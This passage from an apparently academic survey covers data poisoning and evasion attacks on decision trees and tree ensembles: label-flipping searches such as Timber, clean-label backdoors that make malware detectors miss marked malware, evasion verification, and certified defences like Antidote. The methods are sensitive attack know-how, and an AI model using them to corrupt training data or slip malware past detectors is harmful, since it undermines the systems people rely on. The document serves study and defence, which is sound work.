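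Dwyer and Holte's example from real data uses the Lymphography dataset and the C4.5 algorithm. Adding one element to a training set of 106 made C4.5 produce a very different tree, which tests another feature at the root. The added element came from active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which items to have labelled, often those about which the current model is least certain. They studied four such selection methods, with random selection as a baseline. The example is closer to poisoning than a random addition would be, although the selection method was meant to improve the tree.

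Li and Belford (2002), in *Instability of decision tree classification algorithms*, argue that earlier research concentrated on unstable predictions and neglected changes in the tree itself. They start with individual splits, defining the relative sensitivity between two splits as the smallest change to the data that may make the better split the worse one. In the example, the relative sensitivity between the root split and the split just below 4 is four deletions. Li (2001), in a doctoral thesis of the same title, suggests using a tree's sensitivity to judge how much confidence its rules deserve and how long they are likely to remain valid as the data change.

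*Average Sensitivity of Decision Tree Learning* uses a more recent measure, which is roughly how much the output changes on average when one random element is removed. The paper uses it to design a learning algorithm whose trees change less. An average suits noisy data or routine updates, but an attacker will look for the few elements that have a large effect, and the average can be low even when such elements exist.

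None of these measures is enough to determine whether an input is robust to poisoning. Structural stability is stricter than necessary, because a tree can change its rules and still give the input the same label. Semantic stability compares predictions, which are what matter, but it averages over inputs. Even with 92% agreement, an individual loan application could get a different label, as the input at 0 does.

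### How often a deletion forces retraining

The best large-scale evidence on how much of a tree changes when an element is deleted comes from machine unlearning, the removal of particular training data from a finished model. A company may have to do this when a user asks it to delete their records. *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) introduces DaRE ("data removal-enabled") forests, which produce the same result as retraining from scratch but retrain only the parts that need it.

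A DaRE tree stores label counts for the candidate splits at each node. When an element is deleted, the algorithm follows the element's path down from the root, updating these counts and recalculating the scores at each node. If another split now scores best, the algorithm retrains the subtree from that node downward. If the current split remains the best at every node, the algorithm reaches a leaf and only has to update the vote there. The small example showed the same effects, but here the forest is large and the deletions are usually harmless.

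Brophy and Lowd tested the method on 14 datasets with roughly 15,000 to 11 million elements. They measured how many deletions it could process in the time needed to retrain the whole forest once. When the deleted elements were chosen at random, the geometric mean over the datasets was 257. A typical deletion therefore took about 0.4% as long as a full retraining, which would be impossible if deletions regularly changed splits near the root. The results ranged from 6 deletions on one dataset to 12,232 on another.

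Brophy and Lowd also simulated an adversary who draws 1,000 random elements before each deletion and removes the one that causes the most retraining. The average fell to 52, so each deletion took about five times as much work as a random one. On a dataset of bank marketing calls, the additional retraining occurred especially deep in the trees. They attribute this to deep nodes having few elements, which gives each element more influence on the choice of split.

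These figures measure computing time, not the share of deletions that changed a split, and a fast deletion may still have replaced a small subtree. They are also weak evidence about predictions, because the simulated adversary tried to increase computing time rather than change the labels predicted for particular inputs. A DaRE tree also considers only a random sample of thresholds for each feature, between 5 and 50 in the tuned models. An ordinary tree considers all of them, so its best split competes with more alternatives and may be easier to replace.

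Brophy and Lowd reduced retraining further by choosing the splits in the upper levels at random. Such a split has to change only when a deletion leaves one of its sides empty. Label flips cannot change it, since it is chosen without using the labels, but they can still change the greedy splits and the leaves below. On the bank marketing data, ten random levels at the top raised the test error by only about 0.35%. Making every split random reduces accuracy more. On the Higgs dataset of particle collisions, a forest of fully random trees had an accuracy of 60.8%, compared with 74.6% for a standard random forest.

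HedgeCut is another unlearning system that uses randomised trees. As *Machine Unlearning for Random Forest via Method of Images* (2025) describes it, HedgeCut divides nodes into robust and non-robust, depending on how easily deletions affect them. At a robust node, it only has to update the counts. For splits that deletions could overturn, it prepares alternative subtrees in advance. According to Brophy and Lowd, this works only if the share of deleted elements is very small.

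## Changing the training set and changing the input

An attacker who cannot reach the training data may still be able to change the input. A spammer can reword a message until the filter lets it through, and a loan applicant can overstate their income. In these attacks, known as evasion, the attacker leaves the tree unchanged and looks for a similar input that the tree classifies differently. According to Drews and colleagues, most research on robust models concerns attacks at test time, so a "robust decision tree" in the literature may not resist poisoning.

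The two kinds of robustness differ in what they hold fixed. Let f be the finished tree L(T), δ a change to the input, and ‖δ‖ the size of that change. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, call an input x ε-robust if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

This condition applies to a fixed tree as the input varies. Pointwise robustness to poisoning requires the prediction for a fixed input x to stay the same as the training set, and therefore the tree, varies: L(T')(x) = L(T)(x) for every T' in Δ(T).

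An evader must control the input, whereas a poisoner needs a way to change the training data but does not have to change the input, and so can harm a stranger's loan application. An evader acts after training and can often try again, while a poisoner has to choose the changes before training and wait for the model to be retrained.

Evasion also has to be repeated for each input, and each change may make the input less useful to the attacker, since a reworded advertisement still has to sell and altered malware still has to run. One poisoned training set can affect every later input until someone retrains the model on clean data. In the depth-1 tree, deleting the elements at 7, 8, 9 and 10 makes the tree classify every input between 3.5 and 10.5 as black.

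### Neither kind of robustness implies the other

The depth-1 tree classifies an input of 10 as white, and no single deletion from the training set changes that. Even deleting the element at 10, which moves the threshold to 10, leaves the input on the left. But the tree classifies the input as black if an evader raises it by more than 0.5.

The depth-2 tree is the opposite case. It predicts black up to 0.5, so an input of −5 stays black under any shift smaller than 5.5. But deleting the training element at 0 removes the split at 0.5, and the tree then predicts white for the same input.

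The two weaknesses overlap near a threshold. The input 10.2, which the tree classified as black after one deletion, would also be classified as black if an evader raised it by slightly more than 0.3. But distance from a threshold does not protect an input when poisoning changes a vote or replaces a split.

### Finding the smallest change for one tree

Evasion of a single tree is easy to analyse exactly. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) treats each leaf as a box in feature space, because every split on the way to the leaf restricts the range of one feature. The smallest successful change moves the input to the nearest box with a different label. An algorithm can find it by calculating the distance to each such box, in time proportional to the number of nodes.

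With one feature, the boxes are intervals. In the depth-2 tree, an input of 5 is 4.5 away from the black interval on its left and 5.5 away from the one on its right, so the smallest successful change is 4.5.

With several features, the answer depends on the distance measure. Suppose a bank's tree approves applicants with an income above 34 (in thousands), or with an income between 30 and 34 and a debt of at most 10. It rejects an applicant with an income of 28 and a debt of 13. The applicant can meet the first condition by adding 6 to their income, or the second by adding 2 to their income and taking 3 off their debt (ignoring the tiny amount needed to cross a threshold).

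| Measure of the change | To the first box | To the second box |
|---|---|---|
| L₀: number of features changed | **1** | 2 |
| L₁: sum of the changes | 6 | **5** |
| L₂: straight-line distance | 6 | **3.6** |
| L∞: largest single change | 6 | **3** |

L₀ suits an attacker who can forge one document completely, and L∞ suits one who can change everything slightly, such as the pixels of an image. The method works because the tree's boxes stay fixed when only the input changes. Under poisoning, each training set may produce different boxes, so measuring distances in the original tree is not enough.

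### Why ensembles are harder

In an ensemble, an input reaches one leaf in every tree. An evader therefore needs a combination of leaves whose boxes overlap and whose outputs add up to the other label. With 100 trees of eight leaves each, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, although in many of them the boxes do not overlap.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove that finding the nearest evasion is NP-hard. Their proof uses 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". They represent each variable by a feature, with values above 0.5 meaning true, and each of the m clauses by a small tree that outputs −m if the clause is false and +1 otherwise. The sum is m if all clauses hold and at most −1 if any fails, so an input with a positive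 sum exists exactly when the clauses can all be satisfied. A fast evasion method that worked on every ensemble would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The problem remains hard even for shallow trees, since the trees in the proof have only three levels of splits.

The search may still be feasible for particular ensembles. Kantchelian and colleagues write this search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variables represent which splits the altered input passes and which leaf it reaches in each tree. A solver then finds the smallest successful change or proves that none exists, though this may take exponential time.

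Chen and colleagues use the fact that if every pair of boxes in a set overlaps, all the boxes share a common region. This lets them combine the trees step by step and discard impossible combinations early. For a fixed number of features, the exact search takes polynomial time. For larger problems, they calculate a lower bound on the change an evader needs, which is sound but not complete. On a model of 200 boosted trees for handwritten digits, calculating this bound took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for the exact program. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) instead restricts training to "large-spread" ensembles, for which exact verification is fast.

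### How easily real ensembles are evaded

The evidence is mixed. Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models on distinguishing handwritten twos from sixes. Boosted trees and a random forest were among the most accurate, with test errors of 0.25% and 0.20%, but under all four distance measures, smaller changes to the image were enough to fool them than to fool the other models. The comparison with the neural network is not quite fair, because the researchers could only search approximately for changes that fooled it and may have missed smaller ones. But the trees were also easier to fool than a model built from linear classifiers, for which the search was exact.

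*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for network intrusion detection. At the largest perturbation budget, a random forest still detected 99.8% of the altered attacks and XGBoost 99.3%, while a convolutional neural network's detection rate fell to 22.0% under one attack and 18.7% under another. An exact search confirmed that the trees were robust within the permitted changes, but it did not explain why. The robustness of tree ensembles evidently depends on the data and on what the evader may change.

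An evasion can succeed even when the model has no fault, because a boundary between two classes has to lie somewhere. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) examined 258 robustness violations found near 2,200 test points. In 35 cases, nearby training elements also had different labels, so a change in prediction was expected. In 137 cases, the nearby training elements all had the same label, and in the other 86, no training elements were close enough to compare.

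Chandra and colleagues are more concerned with what they call glitches, where the prediction changes and then changes back as one feature rises slightly. The fully grown tree for the 13 elements has a glitch around the element at 4, where its prediction changes from white to black and back. If an attacker inserted that element, they also made it easier to change the tree's prediction for nearby white inputs by altering those inputs slightly.

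### Training trees against evasion

An ordinary learner scores a split on the assumption that inputs will not be altered. Suppose an attacker can shift inputs by up to 1. At the root split of 10.5, elements at 9 or below always go left and those at 12 or above always go right, but the attacker can send the elements at 10 and 11 either way. The depth-1 tree then misclassifies up to four training elements instead of two. An evasion-aware learner accounts for these movable elements when it compares splits.

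*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced a general method of this kind. It approximates the worst case by considering only four possibilities: no attack, all movable elements going left, all going right, or all switching sides. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues object in *Treant* that some other combination may do more harm. Their algorithm, also called Treant, assigns each movable element the larger of its losses in the two leaves, then chooses the split and leaf outputs that minimise the total loss. The algorithm can therefore favour a split that is slightly worse on unaltered data but has fewer elements near its threshold.

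Their example has seven elements with target values −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. An ordinary learner puts the first three in a leaf with output −1 and the rest in a leaf with output 2, for a squared error of 2. If the attacker can push the third element across the threshold, the error rises to 5. Treant keeps this split but sets the outputs to −1.5 and 1.6, which limits the error under attack to 3.7 but raises the error without an attack from 2 to about 3.4.

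Later splits can undo this protection. In the example, the best next split on the right lowers the output for the third element from 1.6 to 1. The attacker now does more damage by leaving that element in the left leaf, and the error under attack rises to 3.75. Treant therefore passes constraints down the tree so that the attacker never gains by changing an earlier choice. Here the constraint keeps the new output at 1.5, and the error under attack falls to 3.

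Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues tested forests of such trees on four datasets, limiting attackers by rules about plausible changes rather than by a simple distance. In the census data, for instance, a person could claim up to four more working hours per week, which used a set amount of the attacker's budget. Under the strongest attack on these data, Treant was 84% accurate, compared with 79% for adversarial boosting, an earlier method by Kantchelian and colleagues, and 74% for the four-case method. On the credit and malware data, Treant and the four-case method were about equal.

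In each round, adversarial boosting adds inputs that evade the model to the training set, with their correct labels. This made the digit model much harder to evade by changing a few pixels, but easier to evade under the other three distance measures. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) uses a similar approach for phishing detection, adding altered examples equal to 25% of the training set. This raised XGBoost's score on the paper's robustness index from 0.372 to 0.755 against the kind of attack used to generate the examples.

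Speed has become a major concern. Gerlach and colleagues gave each method up to 48 hours per dataset on one processor core. Treant mostly failed to finish on the three larger datasets, even though those datasets were limited to 10,000 elements. Two faster methods, GROOT forests and forests trained with a version of the four-case approach, had the best accuracy for their training time, with and without attacks. But methods that trained efficiently typically produced models that took a long time to verify.

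A defender can also replace a tree after an attack. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies sets of small trees with nearly the same accuracy. Evasions designed for the best tree often failed on others, especially those whose predictions differed most from the best tree's.

### Whether this protects against poisoning

Training against evasion does not in general protect against a bounded poisoner, as the 13 elements show. Suppose the evader can shift inputs by less than 0.5. With midpoint thresholds, every element is at least 0.5 from every possible split, so the evader cannot move any element across one. An evasion-aware learner using the same impurity measure would therefore build the same tree as an ordinary learner, even after any deletion. Deleting the elements at 7, 8, 9 and 10 would still change the classification of an input of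 5 to black.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gives a guarantee for a different kind of poisoning, in which the attacker may shift the features of every training element by up to ε but must leave the labels correct. Each clean element then lies within ε of its poisoned version, so a classifier's average loss on the clean data cannot exceed its average loss under the worst shifts of up to ε around the poisoned data. Evasion-aware training tries to minimise this worst-case loss, so it also limits the loss on the clean data.

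The theorem holds for any classifier, including a tree, but it assumes almost the opposite of an attacker with a budget of n, who can change only a few elements but can change them completely. The theorem does not cover label flips, insertions or deletions, and it bounds the average loss without guaranteeing individual predictions. The bound is also of little use if the loss under the worst shifts remains high.

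Experiments with adversarial training on neural networks have had mixed results, even for small shifts. Tao and colleagues used it to recover much of the lost accuracy in tests against six attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), it helped but did not restore the accuracy of a model trained on clean data, and *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) presents poisons designed to defeat it. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) had more success after adapting the training to poisoning. Protection against evasion may also make models more vulnerable to backdoors, as it did in several studies cited in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024). It is uncertain how far these results apply to trees, because trees learn differently.

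### Backdoors combine both changes

A backdoor attack needs both kinds of change, because the pattern planted in the training set has no effect until the attacker also adds it to an input.

Suppose white means harmless and black means malicious, and an attacker can raise the feature of a malicious file but not lower it. The fully grown tree predicts black for everything above 10.5, so raising a file from 12 to 20 doesn't change its prediction. If the attacker inserts one white element at 20 into the training set, the tree adds a split at 17 and predicts white above it. Every input at or below 17 that was black before, including the file at 12, is still black, but raising the file to 20 now makes it white. The attack fails on the depth-1 tree because the right leaf has four black elements and only one white one, so it still predicts black.

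Tests on ordinary inputs between 0 and 14 would not reveal this backdoor. Researchers therefore measure the attack success rate separately from accuracy on clean inputs. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) defines the attack success rate as the share of pattern-carrying inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

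## How damaging changes are found

In an availability attack, an attacker who can flip n labels tries to choose the n elements of the training set T whose flipped labels make the retrained tree as inaccurate as possible. Trying every choice is feasible only for very small n, since there are about 10⁷⁰⁴ ways to choose 500 of 5,000 elements. Attacks on neural networks usually follow gradients, but decision trees have none, so attackers need another way to search.

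### Flipping one label at a time

The obvious shortcut is a greedy search. The attacker flips one label, retrains the tree, measures its accuracy and restores the label. After testing every label this way, the attacker keeps the flip that lowers accuracy most and starts the next round with that flip in place.

The depth-1 tree for the 13 elements starts with two errors, at 0 and 4, where an error is a prediction that differs from the element's original label. Ten of the 13 possible flips change none of its predictions for these elements. Flipping the element at 10 moves the threshold to 9.5, and flipping the one at 11 moves it to 11.5, each adding one error. Flipping the element at 12 to white moves the threshold to 12.5 and adds two errors, at 11 and 12, so a greedy attacker flips 12 first.

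Greedy search can overlook changes that do harm only in combination. Flipping just the element at 1 or just the one at 13 doesn't change the predictions. If the attacker flips both, the root split moves to 1.5, and the tree predicts black below it and white above, which makes six errors. Greedy search never tries this pair because it flips the element at 12 first. Its second flip brings the total to five errors, or to six if the software breaks a tie in the attacker's favour.

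This weakness affects targeted attacks more. Deleting the elements at 7, 8, 9 and 10 changes the prediction for an input of 5, but no three deletions do, so a greedy search that checks only the predicted label would have no basis for choosing the first three. It would need a finer measure, such as how far the competing split is from being chosen.

The other drawback is computation time. Each round requires training one new tree per element, so n rounds require up to |T| · n trees. Calzavara and colleagues give a figure of 2.5 million trees for 5,000 elements and 500 flips. An attacker can save time by ending each round at the first flip that lowers the accuracy at all. If each round then tests a tenth of the elements, the total falls to 250,000 trees.

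### Retraining only the part that changes

Timber, an attack by Calzavara and colleagues, does each of these retrainings with less computation by keeping the parts of the old tree that a flip does not affect.

Timber first marks the stable elements at every node. An element is stable at a node if flipping its label would not change the node's best split. Timber can check this without learning a new tree because a split's score depends only on label counts. Each split has only four kinds of flip, since the flipped element is either white or black and falls on either the left or the right. While learning the tree, Timber computes each candidate split's actual score and up to four hypothetical scores, adjusting the counts by one for each hypothetical score.

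It then compares the best split with every rival. In the example, the elements at 11 and 12 are both black and both lie between the splits x ≤ 10 and x ≤ 12, so flipping either one has the same effect on the two scores. After such a flip, x ≤ 12 scores 4.36 and x ≤ 10 scores 4.61, so both elements are unstable at the root. The element at 10 is unstable too, because of the rival x ≤ 9. The other ten elements are stable. (This calculation uses Gini impurity. Timber uses information gain, but the method works with either.)

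To test a flip, Timber follows the element's path down from the root to the first node where it is unstable, and retrains only the subtree below. If the element is stable at every node on the path, Timber relearns only the leaf. In an example with 1,000 training elements, the affected subtree holds 400 of them. The DaRE forests described earlier save work on deletions in much the same way.

Timber makes the same flips as ordinary greedy search but takes less time. The version with early stopping starts by testing the elements whose flips require retraining the smallest subtrees, and accepts the first flip that lowers the accuracy. If no flip in a round lowers it, both versions make the flip that raises it least, since this may make harmful flips possible later.

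The method extends easily to random forests, whose trees are independent of each other. Timber marks the stable elements in each tree, averages the retraining costs over the trees, and measures the loss of accuracy for the whole forest.

Gradient boosting is harder to attack this way because a flipped label that changes the first tree also changes the targets of all the later ones, leaving little earlier computation to reuse. This slows the search but does not show that boosted trees are safer. Calzavara and colleagues leave this case to future work. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) starts from the expectation that boosted trees are less safe, since mislabelled data is a recognised weakness of boosting.

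### How much damage Timber does

Calzavara and colleagues tested Timber on four public datasets with two classes each. They used 80% of each dataset for training and attacked small random forests of 7 to 15 trees. The attacker knew the training data, the algorithm and its settings, and could flip between 1% and 10% of the training labels, all of them in one class. The running times below are for the full 10%, on 16 parallel threads.

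| Dataset | Elements | Greedy | Timber | Greedy, early stopping | Timber, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 6,598 | over 10 h | 1 h 41 min | 3 h 8 min | 29 min 17 s |
| Wine | 6,497 | 3 h 21 min | 2 h 59 min | 1 h 24 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 6 h 55 min | 3 h 7 min | 1 h 12 min | 14 min 39 s |
| Breast Cancer | 569 | 2 min 38 s | 3 min 23 s | 55 s | 37 s |

The time Timber saves depends on where the unstable nodes are. On Musk2 and Spambase, more than 60% of the elements required retraining on less than half of the training set, averaged over trees and rounds. On Wine, fewer than 30% did, so Timber saved little time. On the small Breast Cancer dataset, marking the stable elements took more time than it saved.

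Calzavara and colleagues report the damage mainly as a drop in the F1 score. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive examples that a model identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. It is more informative than accuracy when one class is much larger than the other. The next table gives the scores after flipping 10% of the labels, with and without two defences.

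| Dataset | Clean data | Timber | Timber, labels cleaned | Timber, bagging | Early stopping | Early stopping, labels cleaned | Early stopping, bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

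Early stopping usually makes the attack somewhat less damaging, but on Musk2 it did slightly more harm than the full search. This can happen because both searches are greedy, and the most harmful flip in one round may leave the attacker in a worse position in the next.

Accuracy on Musk2 fell less sharply, from 0.96 to 0.88, but a model that always predicted the larger class would already be right about 85% of the time. An F1 score of 0.39 alongside an accuracy of 0.88 is possible only if the attacked class is the smaller one, with about 15% of the elements. Flipping 10% of all labels therefore mislabels roughly two thirds of that class, and few models could learn the class well from what is left.

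The first defence cleans the labels before training. It relabels an element to match its nearest neighbours when a large enough share of them have the same label. The second, bagging, trains between 5 and 40 models on small samples of the data and combines their predictions by voting. On average, each defence raised the F1 score by about 0.15, leaving a loss of 0.16 or 0.17. The score recovered almost fully only on the Breast Cancer dataset. Calzavara and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's simplicity, since a single split already reaches an F1 score of 0.95 on it.

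Label cleaning relies on most neighbours being correctly labelled, which may explain its limited success on Musk2. If two thirds of a class are mislabelled, many of its elements will have mostly mislabelled neighbours, and cleaning can then spread the error. Calzavara and colleagues chose the flips without regard to the defences, so an attacker who planned for them might do more damage than the table shows.

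### What these results leave open

Timber is greedy, so the damage it achieves on a dataset is only a lower bound on what a label-flipping attacker with full knowledge could do. An attacker who can also alter features or add training examples may do more damage.

Calzavara and colleagues define accuracy as the share of correct predictions on the test set, but their description of the search also does not specify which data it uses to measure the loss of accuracy. If the search used the same test set as the final evaluation, it could have picked flips that happen to hurt predictions on those particular elements, and the damage on new inputs would probably be smaller than reported. A search on the training set or on separate data would avoid this problem.

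The forests also differ from those in common use. They are small, and Calzavara and colleagues trained them without bootstrap sampling, the random drawing of elements for each tree, so every flipped label reaches every tree. In a standard forest, each tree's sample omits about a third of the elements. This could weaken the attack, although most flips would still reach most trees.

### Flips chosen without knowledge of the model

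The simplest alternative is to flip labels at random. In the 13-element example, a random flip has a ten in thirteen chance of changing no predictions on the training elements. It adds 0.3 errors on average, while the best flip adds two. Real forests show a similar gap. Calzavara and colleagues left random flips out of their comparison because they did so little damage within the budget.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) randomly flipped 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels in 8,000-image training sets from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). A forest of 100 trees never lost more than 0.75 percentage points of accuracy, or 15 of the 2,000 test images, while logistic regression lost up to 7 points. The losses did not grow steadily with the number of flips. On Fashion-MNIST, the forest lost 0.7 points at 5% and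 0.2 at 20%.

These datasets favour the defender because they have ten classes and the attack spreads the wrong labels over nine of them. When 20% of the labels are changed, each wrong class receives only about 2% of a given class's labels, far too few to win a vote in a typical leaf. With two classes, all the wrong labels go to the same alternative. *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022) flipped 10% to 30% of the labels in four datasets and found that accuracy fell as the share rose. Calzavara and colleagues consider flipping that many labels unrealistic.

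Some heuristics fall between random flips and Timber because they use the data but not the learning algorithm. Calzavara and colleagues tested two, both of which finish within seconds. One ranks elements by a score based on entropy, and the other, K-Medoids, divides the elements into two clusters and selects flips by distance. On Musk2, the entropy method reduced the F1 score from 0.88 to 0.49 and Timber with early stopping reduced it to 0.34, so most of the damage on that dataset was possible without any knowledge of the forest. However, Timber and greedy search did more damage than either heuristic on all four datasets.

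### Backdoors in tree ensembles

Backdoors take far fewer changes than these availability attacks because the attacker only has to control a region with few correctly labelled elements, rather than outnumber them throughout the data. In the earlier example, inserting one white element at 20 was enough to control such a region in the fully grown tree.

Severi, Meyer and colleagues applied the idea to a LightGBM model trained to detect malicious Windows programs. Their training set had 600,000 files from the EMBER collection, with 2,351 features each. The attacker adds a pattern to harmless training files, which keep their correct label, and later adds the same pattern to malware so that the detector classifies it as harmless. An attack that uses only correctly labelled elements is called clean-label.

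The attacker chooses the pattern using SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. The strongest version of the attack selects the features with the largest overall influence and gives each one a value that is common in the data but not strongly associated with either class. With eight features in the pattern and 6,000 poisoned files (1% of the training set), the detector recognised on average less than 3% of the marked malware that it had recognised before the attack. When 0.25% of the training set was poisoned, it still missed more than half. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so a normal test would not have revealed the attack.

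Those figures are for an attacker who can set any feature to any value found in harmless files. But real programs have to keep working after they are changed, and many of the features depend on each other. Severi and colleagues wrote a tool that could change 17 of the features in real files. When the attacker was limited to these features and poisoned the same number of files, the detector still recognised 56% of the marked malware. A much weaker attacker, who also had only a fifth of the training data and had to design the pattern on a neural network, lowered detection by about 11 points with 1% poisoned files and by about 40 points with 4%.

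The attack also worked on a random forest that detects malicious PDF files. When 1.5% of the training set carried the pattern, the forest detected on average only 21% of the malware with that pattern, although results varied widely with smaller shares of the training set poisoned.

Severi and colleagues also tried to filter out the poisoned files. The best of their three filters, an isolation forest, flags files that random splits quickly separate from the rest. Applied to the 32 most important features, it removed all 6,000 poisoned files and raised detection of malware carrying the attacker's pattern from 56% to 99%, but it also removed about 11,500 harmless files. The filter found only 204 of the 6,000 poisoned files when the attacker used a pattern designed to blend in. To build this pattern, the attacker picks the feature value most typical of harmless files, keeps only the files that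 have it, and repeats the step with the next feature, so the finished pattern already occurs in real software. The disguise makes the attack weaker, and with the 17 editable features, the detector still recognised 83% of the malware carrying the disguised pattern.

An attacker who can also change labels can control predictions with a simple pattern. Khan and Abusaqer put a white three-by-three-pixel square in the corner of some training images and labelled them all as class 0. The random forest, which random label flips had barely affected, then assigned at least 99.2% of the marked test images to class 0, even when only 5% of the training set was poisoned. Its accuracy on unmarked images fell by at most 0.7 points. The marked images have more effect than random flips because they all have the same label and share a feature that a split can use to separate them from the rest, while random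 flips conflict with each other and with the correct labels around them.

Tables of customers or patients have no such blank corner, and many of their features are categories instead of numbers. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) converts the categories into numbers according to how often they occur, then uses gradients to optimise a pattern on a neural network. The attacker applies this pattern to some training elements, changes their labels, and converts the numbers back into categories. In tests on five datasets, the pattern also worked on XGBoost, which has no gradients for the attacker to follow. With 1% of the training set poisoned, at least 93% of the inputs carrying the pattern received the attacker's label, and accuracy on clean inputs barely changed.

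However, the optimisation may be unnecessary for trees. Tajalli and colleagues also tested a version of BadNets, an older attack, that sets about 8% of the features to randomly chosen valid values. With 2% of the training set poisoned, it did at least as well against XGBoost as their own attack on every dataset (99.7% to 100%, compared with 97.3% to 100%). The optimised pattern had a clearer advantage against the neural networks. It may also be harder to notice, because the optimisation keeps the altered features close to common values. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Pleiter and colleagues have also planted backdoors in XGBoost, including a clean-label version.

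Altered features can also be used in an availability attack. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) added files made for evasion to the training set of a LightGBM malware detector. Even when these files made up 10% of the training set, their effect varied greatly with the program that generated them. Attacks on a single chosen input, without any pattern, have received less attention. Calzavara and colleagues write that targeted and backdoor attacks on tree ensembles have not been deeply investigated, and they leave efficient attacks of this kind and clean-label attacks to future work.

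### How hard it is to find the smallest attack

A defender may want to know the smallest number of changes that would alter a given prediction. Greedy search can give only an upper bound, since it may miss a smaller attack. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the exact number is hard to compute even for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and predict a class from the sign of the sum. In that paper, the number is the fewest label flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives a chosen input the label the attacker wants. Deciding whether this number is below a given limit is NP-complete, so a fast method for all cases is as unlikely as one for 3-SAT.

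Their proof uses the vertex cover problem. Given a network of points joined by lines, the task is to select as few points as possible so that every line has at least one selected end. Gupta and colleagues turn the network into a training set with one feature per point and one extra feature:

- Each point i becomes a negative element in which only feature i is 1.
- Each line between points i and j becomes a positive element in which features i and j and the extra feature are 1.
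- The chosen input has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants it to be negative.

Let wᵢ be the weight of feature i and v the weight of the extra feature. The attacker's goal requires v < 0. A line's element stays positive only if wᵢ + wⱼ + v ≥ 0, so at least one of wᵢ and wⱼ must be positive. A point's element stays negative only if its weight is below zero. So for every line whose own element is unchanged, the attacker has to flip the element of at least one end. Flipping the line's element instead never reduces the total number of flips. The smallest attack therefore needs as many flips as there are points in the smallest set that contains at least one end of every line. For a triangle, that is two.

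This argument leaves out the constant that linear classifiers normally add to the sum. The printed proof allows for a constant but handles it incorrectly. For example, if every weight is 2 and the constant is −3, the classifier already fits all the elements and gives the chosen input the wanted label without any flips. The proof is easy to fix by adding enough copies of a positive element whose features are all 0. The attacker is not allowed enough flips to change every copy, so the constant cannot be negative and the argument holds.

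Gupta and colleagues calculate bounds instead of the exact number. For the lower bound, they divide the training set into parts, find the fewest flips for each part, and add up the results. For the upper bound, they use a modified learning procedure to find flips that work. On a dataset of handwritten digits, changing two labels among thousands was enough to allow a linear classifier that reads a certain 0 as a 4. The definition requires only that such a classifier exists, so the victim's algorithm would not necessarily choose it.

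There seems to be no comparable proof for decision trees. The result for linear classifiers does not carry over directly, because an attack on a tree has to work through one particular greedy algorithm, whereas Gupta and colleagues accept any classifier of the right form. Exhaustive search remains an option for very small budgets. With 1,000 elements, testing each flip on its own requires training 1,000 trees, and testing every pair requires another 499,500.

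## Proving that no n inserted elements changed a prediction

Antidote, a program that Drews and colleagues presented in 2020, tries to prove that elements inserted into a training set did not change a prediction. Searching for an attack and finding none does not prove this, because a better search might find one. Antidote takes a training set T from untrusted sources, a budget n and an input x, and tries to show that x would get the same label no matter which n or fewer elements of T were removed. The removed elements stand for those an attacker may have inserted, so a successful proof means that no insertion of up to n elements changed the prediction for x.

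Antidote analyses ordinary greedy tree learning without altering it. Drews and colleagues contrast this with defences that modify the training procedure and give guarantees that hold only with a certain probability. A proof from Antidote holds with certainty, as long as the attacker inserted at most n elements.

### Running a program on many inputs at once

Antidote uses abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for checking programs without running them on every possible input. Abstract interpretation runs the program once, on a compact description of many inputs. For example, if a program doubles a number and adds 1, running it on the range [0, 10] gives the range [1, 21]. This one calculation covers infinitely many inputs and proves that the result doesn't exceed 21 for any of them.

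Ranges do not record how quantities depend on each other. Subtracting a number from itself always gives 0, but subtracting the range [0, 10] from [0, 10] gives [−10, 10], which contains the true result along with values that cannot occur. A proof based on ranges is therefore sound, because a requirement that holds for the whole range also holds for every real result. It is not complete, because the range may include impossible values that violate the requirement even when every real result satisfies it.

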